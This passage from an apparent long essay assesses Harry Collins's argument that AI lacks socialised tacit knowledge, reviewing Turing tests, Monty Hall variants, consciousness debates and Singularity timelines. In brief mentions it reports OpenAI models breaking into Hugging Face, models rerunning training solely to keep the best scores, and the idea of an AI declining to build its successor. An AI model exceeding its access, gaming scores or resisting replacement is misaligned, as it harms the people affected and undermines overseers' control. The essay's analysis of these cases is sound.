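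Collins also disagrees with people who want to build common sense into machines by hand. In 2019 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed combining deep learning with built-in knowledge about the physical world and everyday life. Collins admires their criticism of AI but considers the remedy a series of "Band-aids". Societies, and groups within them, see the world differently, so a machine filled with the assumptions of Western science would have difficulty learning any others. Summing up his own approach, Collins told Richards that AI is about building a society, not a brain. He thinks built-in knowledge should go no deeper than basic perception, such as recognizing shapes, and that the machine should learn everything else as a child does.

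### Why he sees no reason to expect a Singularity

Richards asked Collins whether the Singularity would ever happen. His answer was short, and one step in it has to be filled in:

1. People could presumably let computers build other computers that get cleverer and cleverer.
2. To become cleverer than people, those computers would need at least a human level of sensitivity to context. (Collins implies this without stating it.)
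3. People don't know how they themselves manage to be so sensitive to context.
4. So they don't know how to build machines that can do it, or machines that could build such machines.
5. So there is no reason, as far as anyone can foresee, to think that computers will become cleverer than people.

Collins thus accepts the beginning of Good's loop but doubts where it leads. He concludes that there is no reason to expect that outcome, which is weaker than saying it won't happen. In *Computer says*, a review of the book, Timms (2018) attributes to him the firmer claim that AI will not exceed human intelligence by Kurzweil's date of 2045. Collins and Thorne return to the cautious version, writing that developments nobody can foresee could undermine their arguments.

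The move from the third step to the fourth is doubtful. People often produce things without knowing how they work. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and engineers train language models whose workings they can't explain in detail. If sensitivity to context can emerge from training, engineers can produce it without knowing how it works.

The second step depends on what "cleverer" means. Being cleverer than people at everything they do requires sensitivity to context. But Collins's argument doesn't apply to Chalmers's case of an explosion in a single ability, such as programming, except to the extent that good programming depends on social judgment.

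Collins also responds to people who fear that superintelligent machines would enslave humans or keep them as pets. He thinks these people treat intelligence as a single quantity, and assume that having more of it automatically makes someone more powerful and dangerous. A group of machines would want to dominate humans only if it had its own culture that valued domination, which puts the feared Singularity at Level V. He told Richards that the idea of brilliant, power-mad minds comes from James Bond films, and that very clever computers might be more like Tibetan monks. Humans would supply the machines' first culture, so much would depend on what they taught. He still thinks it would probably be sensible not to build a Level V society, in case it picked up humanity's violent habits.

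Collins is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to rule, but a machine can do harm without one. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need a culture of their own to do it, and Collins's own example of the missile system involves no wish.

### Surrender to stupid computers

The subtitle of Collins's book is *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*. By "the Surrender" he means that people treat computers as authorities nobody may question, although the computers don't understand the situation. This happens long before superintelligence. In his example, an airline's booking system didn't recognize "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person, so he had to buy a new ticket, even though any employee could have seen what had happened. He also complains about customer service workers who follow the instructions on their screens when they could help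 more by ignoring them.

Baum objects that Collins doesn't discuss the Surrender deeply enough to justify putting it in the title. Psychologists have studied the same behavior for years as "automation bias", but Collins doesn't use their work. Timms thinks Collins blames the wrong party. He argues that computers are neither stupid nor clever, and that the real danger is the power they give people in large organizations, who can now run other people's lives without ever facing them. The ticket story supports Timms at least as well as Collins, because somebody at the airline decided that employees could not overrule the system.

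The warning takes a new form with language models because they sound like experts, whereas the booking system seemed stupid. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, point out that most people have few ways to judge expertise and so rely on how fluently someone speaks. That worked reasonably well when only people could speak fluently. Collins and colleagues are especially worried about citizens who use language models to decide political questions that involve science.

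Deferring to a machine is a mistake only if the machine is less reliable than the person who defers. As AI improves, it will be the more reliable one in more cases, and people will need to know which cases. Collins's warning is therefore still useful, even to readers who think he underestimates the machines.

### Dreyfus and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, was an early critic of AI researchers' ambitions and is best known for his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Collins draws on his work and places himself in the same critical tradition. Dreyfus argued that a machine needs a body. Words such as "good" and "evil" have meaning for people because they live physically in the world, among other people, and things matter to them.

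Collins thinks Dreyfus exaggerated. According to Baum, Collins notes that people born with severe physical disabilities still become fully fluent. His own success among the physicists is similar, since he learned to talk about work he had never done with his hands. If conversation can make up for missing experience, a machine with little or no body might also learn a language well. But Collins also considers the possibility that a robot might have to share something like meals to be accepted as a member of society, and in 2021 he wrote that the argument about bodies probably had some way to go.

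Collins agrees with Dreyfus that a whole society of machines would need suitable bodies, because somebody has to play tennis before anyone can talk about tennis rackets. He imagines a society of intelligent, talking dogs that might invent a language. The dogs could not keep a word for a tennis racket for long unless they stayed in contact with people. Similarly, machines at Level V, which develop human-like cultures by themselves, would need bodies that could play tennis or cricket about as well as people do, even if they never played.

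A follower of Dreyfus would build a robot, while a follower of Collins would first try to have the machine take part in the right conversations. AI researchers may want to do neither. Baum reports that about a decade before his review, he helped run a survey in which most of the experts on artificial general intelligence expected a text or voice connection to be enough. He suspects they are right, but their answers were predictions, and no such system existed at the time.

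### What he says about consciousness

Collins says little about consciousness in these texts and offers no theory of it. Readers sometimes take him to be arguing that machines can't be conscious. Timms encourages this reading by contrasting him with computer scientists who believe that a fast enough computer will acquire both consciousness and general intelligence, but that describes his opponents' position.

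Collins separates consciousness from intelligence. In 2021 he wrote that a machine at Level III, with a full human ability to understand social context, would not have to be conscious. He was unsure about Level IV, where the machine must also work in broadly the same way as a human mind. He noted that people perform the same actions with varying degrees of awareness, and that some say a truly skilled athlete doesn't consciously attend to the movements at all. If it is unknown whether people need consciousness to act intelligently, there are no grounds for insisting that machines do.

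Collins and Thorne take a similar position on understanding. They call language models "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies". Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. Collins and Thorne use it for something that seems intelligent and socialized but lacks human-like understanding, and they say nothing about experience. They add that language models may really understand and that people may be zombies, but say they don't intend to explore either question. They want to know only how well the machines can imitate people, given how differently the two acquire their knowledge. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on whether any machine is or could be conscious.

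### The argument after large language models

In 2018 Collins expected the techniques of the time to fall well short of human fluency, but language models have since become too fluent for him to simply repeat his case. He had already praised deep learning in 2021 for extracting meaning from the language of the internet. He thought even the racism and sexism that such systems picked up were a triumph of sorts, because they showed that the systems could absorb a society's habits. Collins and Thorne now say that neural networks come much closer to being part of human society than earlier AI did. They count this as a success for sociology, because the machines improved by learning from the language of whole communities.

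They still consider language models only partly socialized, because the internet contains what people have written down and new knowledge begins in speech. A new scientific idea first circulates among a few experts who know and trust each other. They argue about it, reject most of the competing ideas, and only later write papers. Emails and text messages count as part of the conversation if the people already know each other from meeting face to face. Language models don't take part in these discussions, so they learn what experts think after the experts have mostly made up their minds.

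A person's exposure to society is also structured. A physicist belongs to a family and a country, then learns physics in general, then joins a specialty, and at each stage particular people correct the newcomer's mistakes. A language model takes in the writing of all groups together, including that of cranks, which is why Collins says that learning from the internet isn't socialisation.

Morality raises the same problem. Collins and Thorne cite two earlier papers, including Collins's *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, which argue that people build a moral compass in ways that language models cannot, and that people assess their own expertise before they claim to know something. A model's moral ideas come from its training text. Everyday talk on the internet is often ugly, so companies correct their models afterwards, a process AI researchers call alignment. Collins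 and colleagues warn that anyone who can remove bad influences this way can also add them, which they call "malignment".

But children also repeat ugly things they hear, and adults correct them. Collins and Thorne call people's corrections to language models "retrospective socialisation", which suggests that the difference between children and models is partly one of degree. The remaining difference is that a child has many teachers, who disagree with each other and whom nobody controls, while one company can change a model's values for all its users at once.

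The boldest part of the new argument explains why language models keep improving. Collins and Thorne say that people discuss a problem until they settle on a solution, which then enters the text that models learn from. The models then solve the problem and seem to have become cleverer, but Collins and Thorne argue that "the intelligence is in the humans, not the LLMs". Developers can also insert the answer by hand. Models should therefore keep failing to solve truly new problems, and Collins and Thorne tested this prediction with a puzzle of their own.

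They make both a strong and a modest version of this claim. At one point they write that language models seem to be getting cleverer *only* because humans are. Elsewhere they accept that better designs and training methods bring real improvements, and say they are describing one class of apparent gains. The modest version is plausible, because models do learn published answers. The strong version would be true only if models never solved a problem that people hadn't already solved.

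Other researchers define "tacit knowledge" in a way that makes it easier for machines to have. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which requires that a system's internal structure represent a body of rules and systematically cause the system to follow them. Budding and Collins may both be right, because Budding's argument is about the inside of a single system and Collins's is about what a community shares. For example, a model could have absorbed the unwritten rules of English grammar and still not know what gravitational-wave physicists said to each other over lunch last week.

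Collins and Thorne expect that limit to weaken as machines get better at handling speech. They can imagine placing a language model in a community of physicists, where it would pick up the field by listening, as Collins did. It would still lack a physicist's earlier training, but they suggest developers could give models a more structured upbringing and use them for experiments on socialisation that nobody could ethically perform on children. They also consider this dangerous. Groups of scientists control who takes part in their conversations, but if models learned continuously from everyone's speech, no company could check or correct it all.

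## How Collins's claims have fared when tested

Collins's 2018 book includes several tests for readers to try on their own phones and computers. He calls them "disenchantment devices" because they are meant to keep people from being fooled by a machine's apparent intelligence. He and his colleagues have since put new questions to language models. Machines now pass the best-known of the 2018 tests, but there is still no result for the hardest one, a long Turing test with expert judges.

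### Translation and editing

Collins's first test, which he described to Richards, uses the sentence "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy in the first and the suitcase in the second. In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to write *il* in the first sentence and *elle* in the second. Google Translate treated "it" as the trophy both times.

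Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls an early contest in New York at which AI companies either refused to take part or entered programs that did very badly. But by 2019, programs based on language models were answering more than 90 percent of the English schemas correctly. Davis, Marcus and others later published a paper on the defeat of the challenge. Today's language models also choose the right French pronouns, though success on the trophy sentence alone proves little because the sentence is now so famous.

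The second test is to translate a cricket phrase into another language and back. The phrase, "I field at short leg", means that the speaker stands close to the batter, ready for a catch. In 2018 it came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which people speak in countries where cricket is popular. It came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". When Baum tried Chinese again in 2020, he got "I am in short leg field". He knows almost nothing about cricket, but he could see that this was wrong because the verb "field" had become a noun.

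Collins's theory explains this pattern, since the translation worked where the society plays cricket. But more is written about cricket in Hindi than in French, so a theory based only on the amount of text predicts the same result. The success in Hindi counts slightly against Collins's theory, because Google Translate had never taken part in Indian life. Baum's attempt is also too old to show how current systems would do. They can explain what short leg is, which is most of what the translation requires.

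In Collins's editing test, a machine has to correct a faulty passage as well as a literate person would. A good editor would leave the deliberate misspelling in "My brother always writes 'wierd'", but the spellcheckers of 2018 would have marked it as an error. Language models can handle such sentences because they take context into account. A harder version of the test requires knowing what a particular group of people would accept. FrontierCode 2.0 applies such a standard to software, and the best model in Anthropic's comparison scored just under half, well short of what one would expect from a trusted colleague.

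### Turing tests with ordinary judges

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Machines have now passed that mark. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes the main experiments. In one, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge talk to both a person and GPT-4.5 and choose which was human. The judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of games. In an earlier experiment, each judge talked to a single partner. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, and real people did so in 66 percent. In a much larger game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a machine. They identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent when the partner was a machine.

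The 73 percent figure depends on instructions that told GPT-4.5 what kind of person to play. In Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. Collins could fairly claim this as support, because the people who wrote the instructions supplied some of the social knowledge.

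The experiments also fall short of what Collins asked for. He wanted highly skilled judges who could ask about anything over a long period. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the conversations lasted 5 or 15 minutes, and most of the judges were students or people recruited online. Judges who choose the machine over a real person almost three times out of four are probably relying on poor clues. Collins set out his stricter conditions in 2018, when machines were still failing much easier tests, so he did not invent them to escape defeat.

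Collins told Richards that he could not foresee a way for machines to pass a good enough Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil's date. His test would include Winograd schemas, which are no longer an obstacle for machines. It would also require skilled judges, and whether machines can pass with such judges is still unresolved.

Collins gives speech a special place in human knowledge, but most Turing tests use typing. *Human or Machine?* (Li et al., 2026) reports a first Turing test for systems that converse aloud. It found that ordinary AI models were unreliable at judging whether a speaker was a person or a machine, which is a kind of social judgment.

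### Questions for a gravitational-wave physicist

Collins himself is the closest thing to an expert judge in the published tests. He and his colleagues asked several language models two of his questions about gravitational waves. One was whether detectors such as LIGO, the American observatory that first found the waves, could pick up an unusual kind of wave called a breathing mode. Most of the answers were bland descriptions of how the detectors work. Some included suggestions that nobody who had worked with a detector would make, because such a large instrument cannot be turned to face another way.

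The other prompt falsely stated that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked the models to write up the discovery for a physics journal. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. None noticed that a system with such a heavy black hole would produce gravitational waves too low in frequency for LIGO to identify.

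Collins's theory predicts these kinds of mistakes, but the second prompt told the models to write a paper, not to check whether the discovery was possible. A model might be able to state the limit on neutron stars and still follow the instruction. Asking each model afterwards whether anything was wrong with the discovery would show whether it had missed the problem or was only following the prompt.

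Two physicists marked GPT-5.1's answers to ordinary questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and mostly gave them 7 to 9 out of 10. Collins and colleagues concede that their own two prompts took considerable expertise to write and lay outside the mainstream discussion, so the failures on them were perhaps not surprising.

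Collins and Thorne did not show any language model the fringe paper that physicists declined to study, though the case is often taken as another test that machines failed. They compared the physicists' explanations from 2014 with what a model could learn from published text. An actual test would give models and physicists the same set of new papers, some of them from the fringe, and compare which ones each selected for reading.

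### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne ran two prompts in April 2025. In one, they asked models whether vaccines cause autism. Their text mentions 18 models, but their table lists 19, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. All of them answered no. Collins and Thorne wanted a baseline to see whether the answers change if politicians fund research that supports the opposite view.

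The other prompt was a twist on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game-show host. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three.

In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this is because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had put in the answer by hand.

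To test this explanation, they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. They imagined survivors of an apocalypse playing the game and asked whether the contestant should switch. A goat gives milk and meat, while a car is of little use without petrol. Someone who wants a goat should keep the first door, which has a two in three chance of hiding one.

| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 20 | 14 |
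| Answers counted | 20 | 10 |
| Considered that a goat might now be worth more | 0 | 10 |

The difference is striking, but the comparison was not quite fair. The people had just heard the original puzzle and its solution, so the apocalypse stood out as the one new element, whereas the models received only the new version. Collins and Thorne also discarded four human answers, including a "yes" and a "no" given without reasons. If they had counted these, the human score would have been ten out of 14. The 20 models were not independent subjects either, since six came from OpenAI and four from Google. Two of the ten people also wrongly thought the odds between the last two doors were even.

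Even so, all 20 models missed something that most people noticed. Collins and Thorne suggest that models overlook small changes to the standard puzzle because so much has been written about it, a problem AI researchers call overshadowing. They give two other examples, both from the writer Nikhil Anand's tests of GPT-4o. When asked about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which a dead cat is shut in a box with a radioactive isotope, the model gave the cat a 50 percent chance of being alive. When asked how a farmer and one goat could cross a river in a boat that holds both, it had the farmer row back and forth.

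One of their results counts against their explanation. Collins made up a version of Monty Hall in which the goats defecate on the way to their boxes, leaving a trail that shows where they are. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Nobody had published that version, so the model could not have learned the answer from a discussion of it. It may have learned from Fraser's glass doors that visible clues matter more than odds, but applying a lesson to a new case is much of what people mean by reasoning. Collins and Thorne admit that how ChatGPT solved the problem "remains a puzzle".

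They also predicted that models would solve the post-apocalypse version within a year or two, because their own paper would add it to the written record. This prediction is hard to disprove, since failure would seem to support the theory and success could be explained by the publication. A better experiment would use many new puzzles, keep them secret, and give half of them to each new generation of models. If scores on unseen puzzles kept rising, published answers could not be the reason.

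### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Rob Evans published a classification of 13 ways in which language models fail. In three of them, models fail to reflect on their own knowledge. Four concern how models deal with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the idea behind the classification is that children acquire a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they don't know. Language models instead have a "response imperative", and tend to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

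The classification gives one example of each kind of failure, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The university's account does not name the models involved or mention any attempt to repeat the examples on newer ones, so the list can't show whether the weaknesses are permanent or limited to particular versions.

Other evidence suggests that some of them last. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models, all of which had trouble with false statements that began with "I believe that". More recently, one of Kirgis and colleagues' research agents drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol honestly reported a negative result on one of the same projects.

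### How much society gets into text

Baum had already complained that Collins's 2018 book drew little on AI research. About half of its short bibliography was Collins's own work, and the book contained almost nothing about alternatives to deep learning. Baum also doubted that language was necessarily more important for AI than other abilities, such as common sense.

Collins underestimated the techniques only partly because he didn't know them well. Baum thought in 2020 that Collins was probably right about the limits of deep learning, and Marcus and Davis, who knew the field well, had made much the same argument. They all expected deep learning to struggle where it had few examples to learn from. Most researchers in Baum's old survey thought a text or voice connection would be enough for general AI, and that view has held up better so far. Language models learned to resolve Winograd schemas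 and pass short Turing tests without having a body or taking part in social life.

This suggests that text carries more social knowledge than Collins allowed, and his own view that "language contains practice" helps to explain why. People also write down much of their social life when they argue in online forums, correct newcomers, apologize, gossip and explain jokes. Training on all this gives a model millions of examples of people telling each other that a remark was out of place.

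Collins replies that the internet has no structure. He imagines a newborn baby who can read, with only the internet to learn from. The baby would encounter every opinion at once, with no family to establish that some things are true, and would never form a stable picture of the world. But language models faced with the same confusion give fairly stable answers, as they did about vaccines. Collins attributes part of this to the people who correct the models after training. He may be right, but then a fairly small amount of correction can make up for much of the missing upbringing.

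Text lacks the conversations that nobody records. The bizarre answers about detectors fit this explanation, since people who work with an instrument rarely write down that it can't be turned. But someone could state that fact in a sentence, and a model could learn it from there.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the sweeping conclusions people tend to draw from single results, such as that a model is stupid because it misses the point about the goat, or that it has overtaken humanity because it helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. They think no single scale can rank people and machines, because there are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them.

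They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence works differently inside, so it can far surpass people at one task and fail at another that any child could do. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool us in ways that might look ridiculous to a being that didn't make the same mistakes, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Similarly, one bizarre error does not show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ score does not show that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

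On this view, Collins's tests measure how familiar a machine is. That is reasonable, since he wants to know whether machines can take a person's place in society without anyone noticing. But a low score doesn't show that the machine is unintelligent in other ways.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning applies to isolated mistakes, and a pattern of mistakes is better evidence. Collins would have found a real weakness if models failed hundreds of different puzzles by missing how a change in circumstances alters what people want. He and Thorne have so far published one such puzzle.

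### Which predictions have failed

Collins's expectations have a mixed record:

| What Collins or his co-authors expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning will not master sentences that depend on context, such as the trophy and the suitcase | Failed |
| Models fail when a new kind of question has no discussion in the written record | Failed in mathematics and for the goats' trail; held for the post-apocalypse game in 2025 |
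| Models are at doctoral level in searching the literature but not in original thought | Failed in mathematics; held for two research projects in AI |
| Computers will vastly outstrip people in bar exams and may surpass them in fields with uniform procedures | Largely borne out |
| Fluent models make mistakes that specialists would catch | Held |
| Computers can contribute little to policy sciences, such as the study of pandemic lockdowns | No direct test |
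| Models cannot sort fringe papers from promising ones as physicists do | No direct test |
| Gradual improvement will not produce a machine that passes a demanding Turing test | No direct test |
| Gradual improvement will not reach Level III, where machines repair people's speech as well as people repair theirs | No agreed measure |

Collins's claims have failed most seriously in mathematics. Collins and Thorne published their paper in April 2026, and within eight months AI systems had proved conjectures that no human had proved, so the proofs could not have come from human writing. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can produce new knowledge in "hypernormal" fields, where everyone agrees on the procedures, and mathematicians agree almost completely on what counts as a proof. This exception saves the theory of tacit knowledge, but not their broader statement that language models seem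 to be getting cleverer *only* because humans are.

The predictions that held mostly concern errors in work that nobody can check automatically. Some of the evidence comes from models more than a year old.

### Can the theory be refuted?

Machines have passed one test after another, and critics have responded with harder ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that the standard for "human-level" intelligence keeps shifting, as it did after computers mastered chess. If Collins can always find another test, it is hard to see what result would prove him wrong.

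Collins met this objection in 2024, when an anonymous referee called his paper out of date before it had appeared. Collins had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it had credited him with six books, four of which were wrong in some way. One did not exist, and two had titles adapted from other people's books. The referee tried a later version and did not get the same mistakes. Collins answered that developers might have fixed that one example by checking titles against a list. If they had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked, because that would teach us about both machines and people.

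Collins's best answer is that outside critics should act as a "red team", the group that plays the enemy in a military exercise. They should claim that AI will never manage one thing without first doing another, and "when/if we are proved wrong, we will all have learned something." His example is Hubert Dreyfus, who predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. Dreyfus was wrong, but his argument helped people see that the winning machines did not play as humans do. Collins also admits that he is not up to date with the technology and would have no hope of passing as an AI researcher in an imitation game.

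This is a good defense of criticism, and Collins is right that a passed test is more informative when someone has said in advance why it should be impossible. But it gives little reason to rely on the theory's predictions, since a red team can be useful even if it is wrong every time.

Collins says that mastering a language requires socialisation, so a machine that mastered one without being socialised would prove him wrong. Models mastered Winograd schemas by reading. He can reply that reading the internet is partial socialisation, and he has moved in that direction by praising neural networks for coming closer to human society. But if he counts every success as evidence of some socialisation, no machine could prove him wrong.

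To avoid this, Collins would have to keep to his more specific claim that scientists learn to judge new ideas through spoken conversation in small, closed groups. Gravitational-wave physicists could test that claim by questioning a model trained only on text, as they once questioned Collins, and then asking it to sort a pile of unpublished papers. Collins passed the first test himself, so it would be hard for him to call it too easy. He thinks that even he lacks the physics training needed for the second. If a model did as well as the physicists on both tests, that would show that their judgment can be learned without joining their conversations.

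## Whether consciousness or social understanding affects the timing

Many critics of the Singularity think machines lack something essential. Collins thinks they lack a place in society, and others think they lack consciousness. Either one affects the date only if some step towards an intelligence explosion requires it.

### Whether any step needs a conscious machine

The standard arguments for a singularity contain no step that requires machines to be conscious. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and Chalmers measured intelligence by behavior so that he could leave consciousness aside. The growth models have terms for research input, software efficiency and compute, but none for conscious experience. They would give the same date for two AI systems that wrote the same code and ran the same experiments, even if only one of them felt anything.

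Vinge and Kurzweil both expected machines to become self-aware, but neither based the acceleration on self-awareness. Vinge did worry that machines that could never become self-aware might also fail at design. The connection between self-awareness and design ability needs a separate argument, which several critics have tried to supply.

Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto, calls consciousness "an essential ingredient for achieving Singularity". In *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?*, Logan (2017) bases this partly on the role of emotion in human thought, quoting the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who wrote that emotion is "always in the loop of reason" and critical to learning and memory. In *AI and the Singularity*, Logan and Braga (2020) add curiosity, imagination, intuition, humor and more than a dozen other traits that they think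 supporters of the Singularity ignore.

This is evidence about how people reason, and machines may reason differently. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October, so anyone who thinks creative reasoning requires emotion has to accept either that those models have emotions or that the proof took no creative reasoning.

Logan also quotes a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block that weakens his own case. Block separates phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. A researcher needs information to be available in this way, but an AI agent that reads an error message, works out the cause and rewrites the program also uses information like this, whether or not it feels anything.

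### Bishop's humanity gap

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop expects a permanent "humanity gap" because, he argues, computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight.

Bishop has his own argument that no program produces conscious experience. Suppose that running a certain program did. For any limited stretch of time, one can match the program's successive states to those of any physical object, such as a rock. The rock would then have the same experience, which Bishop finds absurd. Chalmers and others have criticized the argument, but even if it is sound, it does not imply anything about how well a computer can do research.

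Bishop's case about understanding relies on Searle's argument about a man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. The man's answers are perfect, but in practice a lack of understanding might cause mistakes. Bishop cites researchers who found that an image-recognition network misidentified pictures after changes too small for people to notice. If a lack of understanding causes errors like these, it could slow research, because somebody has to find them.

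Bishop's argument about mathematical insight draws on Penrose, who starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, some true statements have no proof within the system. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds must do something that no computer can. This year's computer-checked proofs show how much a machine can achieve within a formal system. They don't refute Penrose, because each of them stays within such a system, but it is hard to think of a step in AI research that depends on seeing the truth of an unprovable statement.

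Bishop concludes that a person working with an AI system will always be more capable than the system alone, and that there will therefore be no Singularity. Even if he is right about the partnership, machines working alone could still improve one another quickly. One of his examples shows that runaway feedback can occur without understanding. In 2011, two Amazon pricing programs with no understanding of books reacted to each other's prices until a scholarly book about flies cost $23,698,655.93.

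### Whether consciousness matters for prediction

In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as "between you and your dictionary". The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu replies in The Hinternet that it "matters predictively" whether AI becomes conscious and has wants, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines become conscious.

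Yudkowsky and Soares are right that anyone can predict Stockfish will punish a blunder without knowing whether it wants anything. In unfamiliar situations, though, a conscious desire might lead to different behavior from a trained habit that resembles one. The difference would matter more for how dangerous a machine is than for when it arrives. But Chalmers thought that an AI system might decline to build its successor. If only conscious machines can care about being replaced, consciousness could delay an intelligence explosion.

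In *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, separates intelligence from consciousness, writing that a superintelligence "could be experientially empty". She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a test for machine consciousness that checks whether a machine grasps experience without having been taught about it. She thinks the test can't work on large language models, because they have read so much human writing about the mind. So if the Singularity required consciousness, nobody could find out by asking a language model whether it met the requirement.

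The idea that machines could be intelligent without being conscious is older than today's AI. Big Questions Online's *Will Machines Ever Become Human?* (2012) predicted that computers would almost certainly become intelligent but would never be conscious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?*, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, also denies that AI systems can be conscious, yet he writes about the challenge of controlling something "more intelligent than all of humanity". He thinks control might be impossible if such a system believed that it was conscious and had rights. Suleyman was criticizing Anthropic, which is both a competitor and a major supplier of Microsoft, but his point doesn't depend on that dispute.

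Beliefs about consciousness could affect the timing even if consciousness itself does not. If lawmakers decided that AI systems could suffer, they might restrict companies' experiments on them. Such restrictions would be one of Chalmers's defeaters, and they would take effect whether or not the lawmakers were right.

### Collins's critique as an argument about dates

Collins also thinks that making a language model conscious would not give it what it lacks. He imagines a baby who can read but has only the internet to learn from. The baby is conscious, but it still forms no stable picture of the world.

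Applied to automated AI research, his theory leads to this argument:

1. Research at the frontier of a science requires collective tacit knowledge.
2. Only socialisation can provide that knowledge.
3. Machines are not socialised.
4. So machines cannot do frontier research alone.
5. AI research is frontier research, so recursive self-improvement cannot begin.

This list doesn't give a date for the singularity, because the date depends on how much of AI research requires such knowledge and how soon machines could acquire it or find a way around it.

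### How much of AI research is routine

Collins, Shrager and colleagues (2023), in *Hypernormal science and its significance*, describe the stages by which a field becomes routine enough for machines. The right-hand column below applies their list to AI research:

| Stage | What people in the field share or can do | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| a | Agree on the basic concepts | Mostly |
| b | Agree on the principles of experiment | Yes: change one thing, retrain and compare |
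| c | Agree on the best experiments and equipment | Largely, though benchmarks wear out |
| d | Speak a common language that lets specialists coordinate | Yes |
| e | Have the same practical skills, so that anyone can take over anyone's task | In small experiments, but not in the largest training runs |
| f | Hire outside firms for routine scientific work | For some data and testing |
| g | Give parts of the work to people who need only instructions | For labeling text |
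| h | Give parts of the work to machines | For much of the coding and for improving a known score |

Gravitational-wave detection had reached stage d, while parts of molecular biology had gone further. Collins gives an example of stage g in AI, in which OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text samples to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labeled the toxic ones. Money also matters, as Collins and colleagues note that the wealthy medical industry pushed molecular biology towards industrial methods, and AI companies have at least as much to gain from making their research routine.

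They warn against mistaking a science's typical specialties for the whole science. In AI, improving a small model against a fixed score is among the most routine kinds of research, but deciding what to try in the next full-scale training run is not routine.

AI researchers can also repeat most of their experiments. Physicists could not reproduce the signal that reached the gravitational-wave detectors on 14 September 2015, and Collins watched them spend five months looking for flaws before they announced it. An AI researcher who doubts a result can often train the model again, and so relies less on the kind of shared judgment the physicists needed.

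Test scores do not replace all of the social understanding that research requires. In Epoch AI's experiment, two models repeated their training runs solely to keep the best scores. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often, so they are more like gravitational-wave detections than like experiments that are easy to rerun. A score also means little if the test measures the wrong thing. Collins calls a similar problem the experimenter's regress: researchers need a working instrument to find the right result, but they need to know the right result to tell whether the instrument works. Someone who designs a test of general intelligence faces the same circular problem.

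Logan and Braga give an example of judgment that routine methods can lack. In 2017 automated software reported a signal at the gravitational-wave detector in Hanford, Washington, but not at the other two detectors. The scientist Reed Essick searched the data from Livingston, Louisiana, and found the same signal, which the software had thrown out because of a glitch. The signal came from two merging neutron stars, an event that nobody had observed before.

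One rescue is far too little evidence for Logan and Braga's conclusion that AI alone will never entirely replace human intelligence. The software was following a fixed rule, and a current AI agent could search the discarded data if asked. It is less clear that the agent would think to do so by itself, and Collins's argument is about that kind of judgment.

### How machines might acquire the missing judgment

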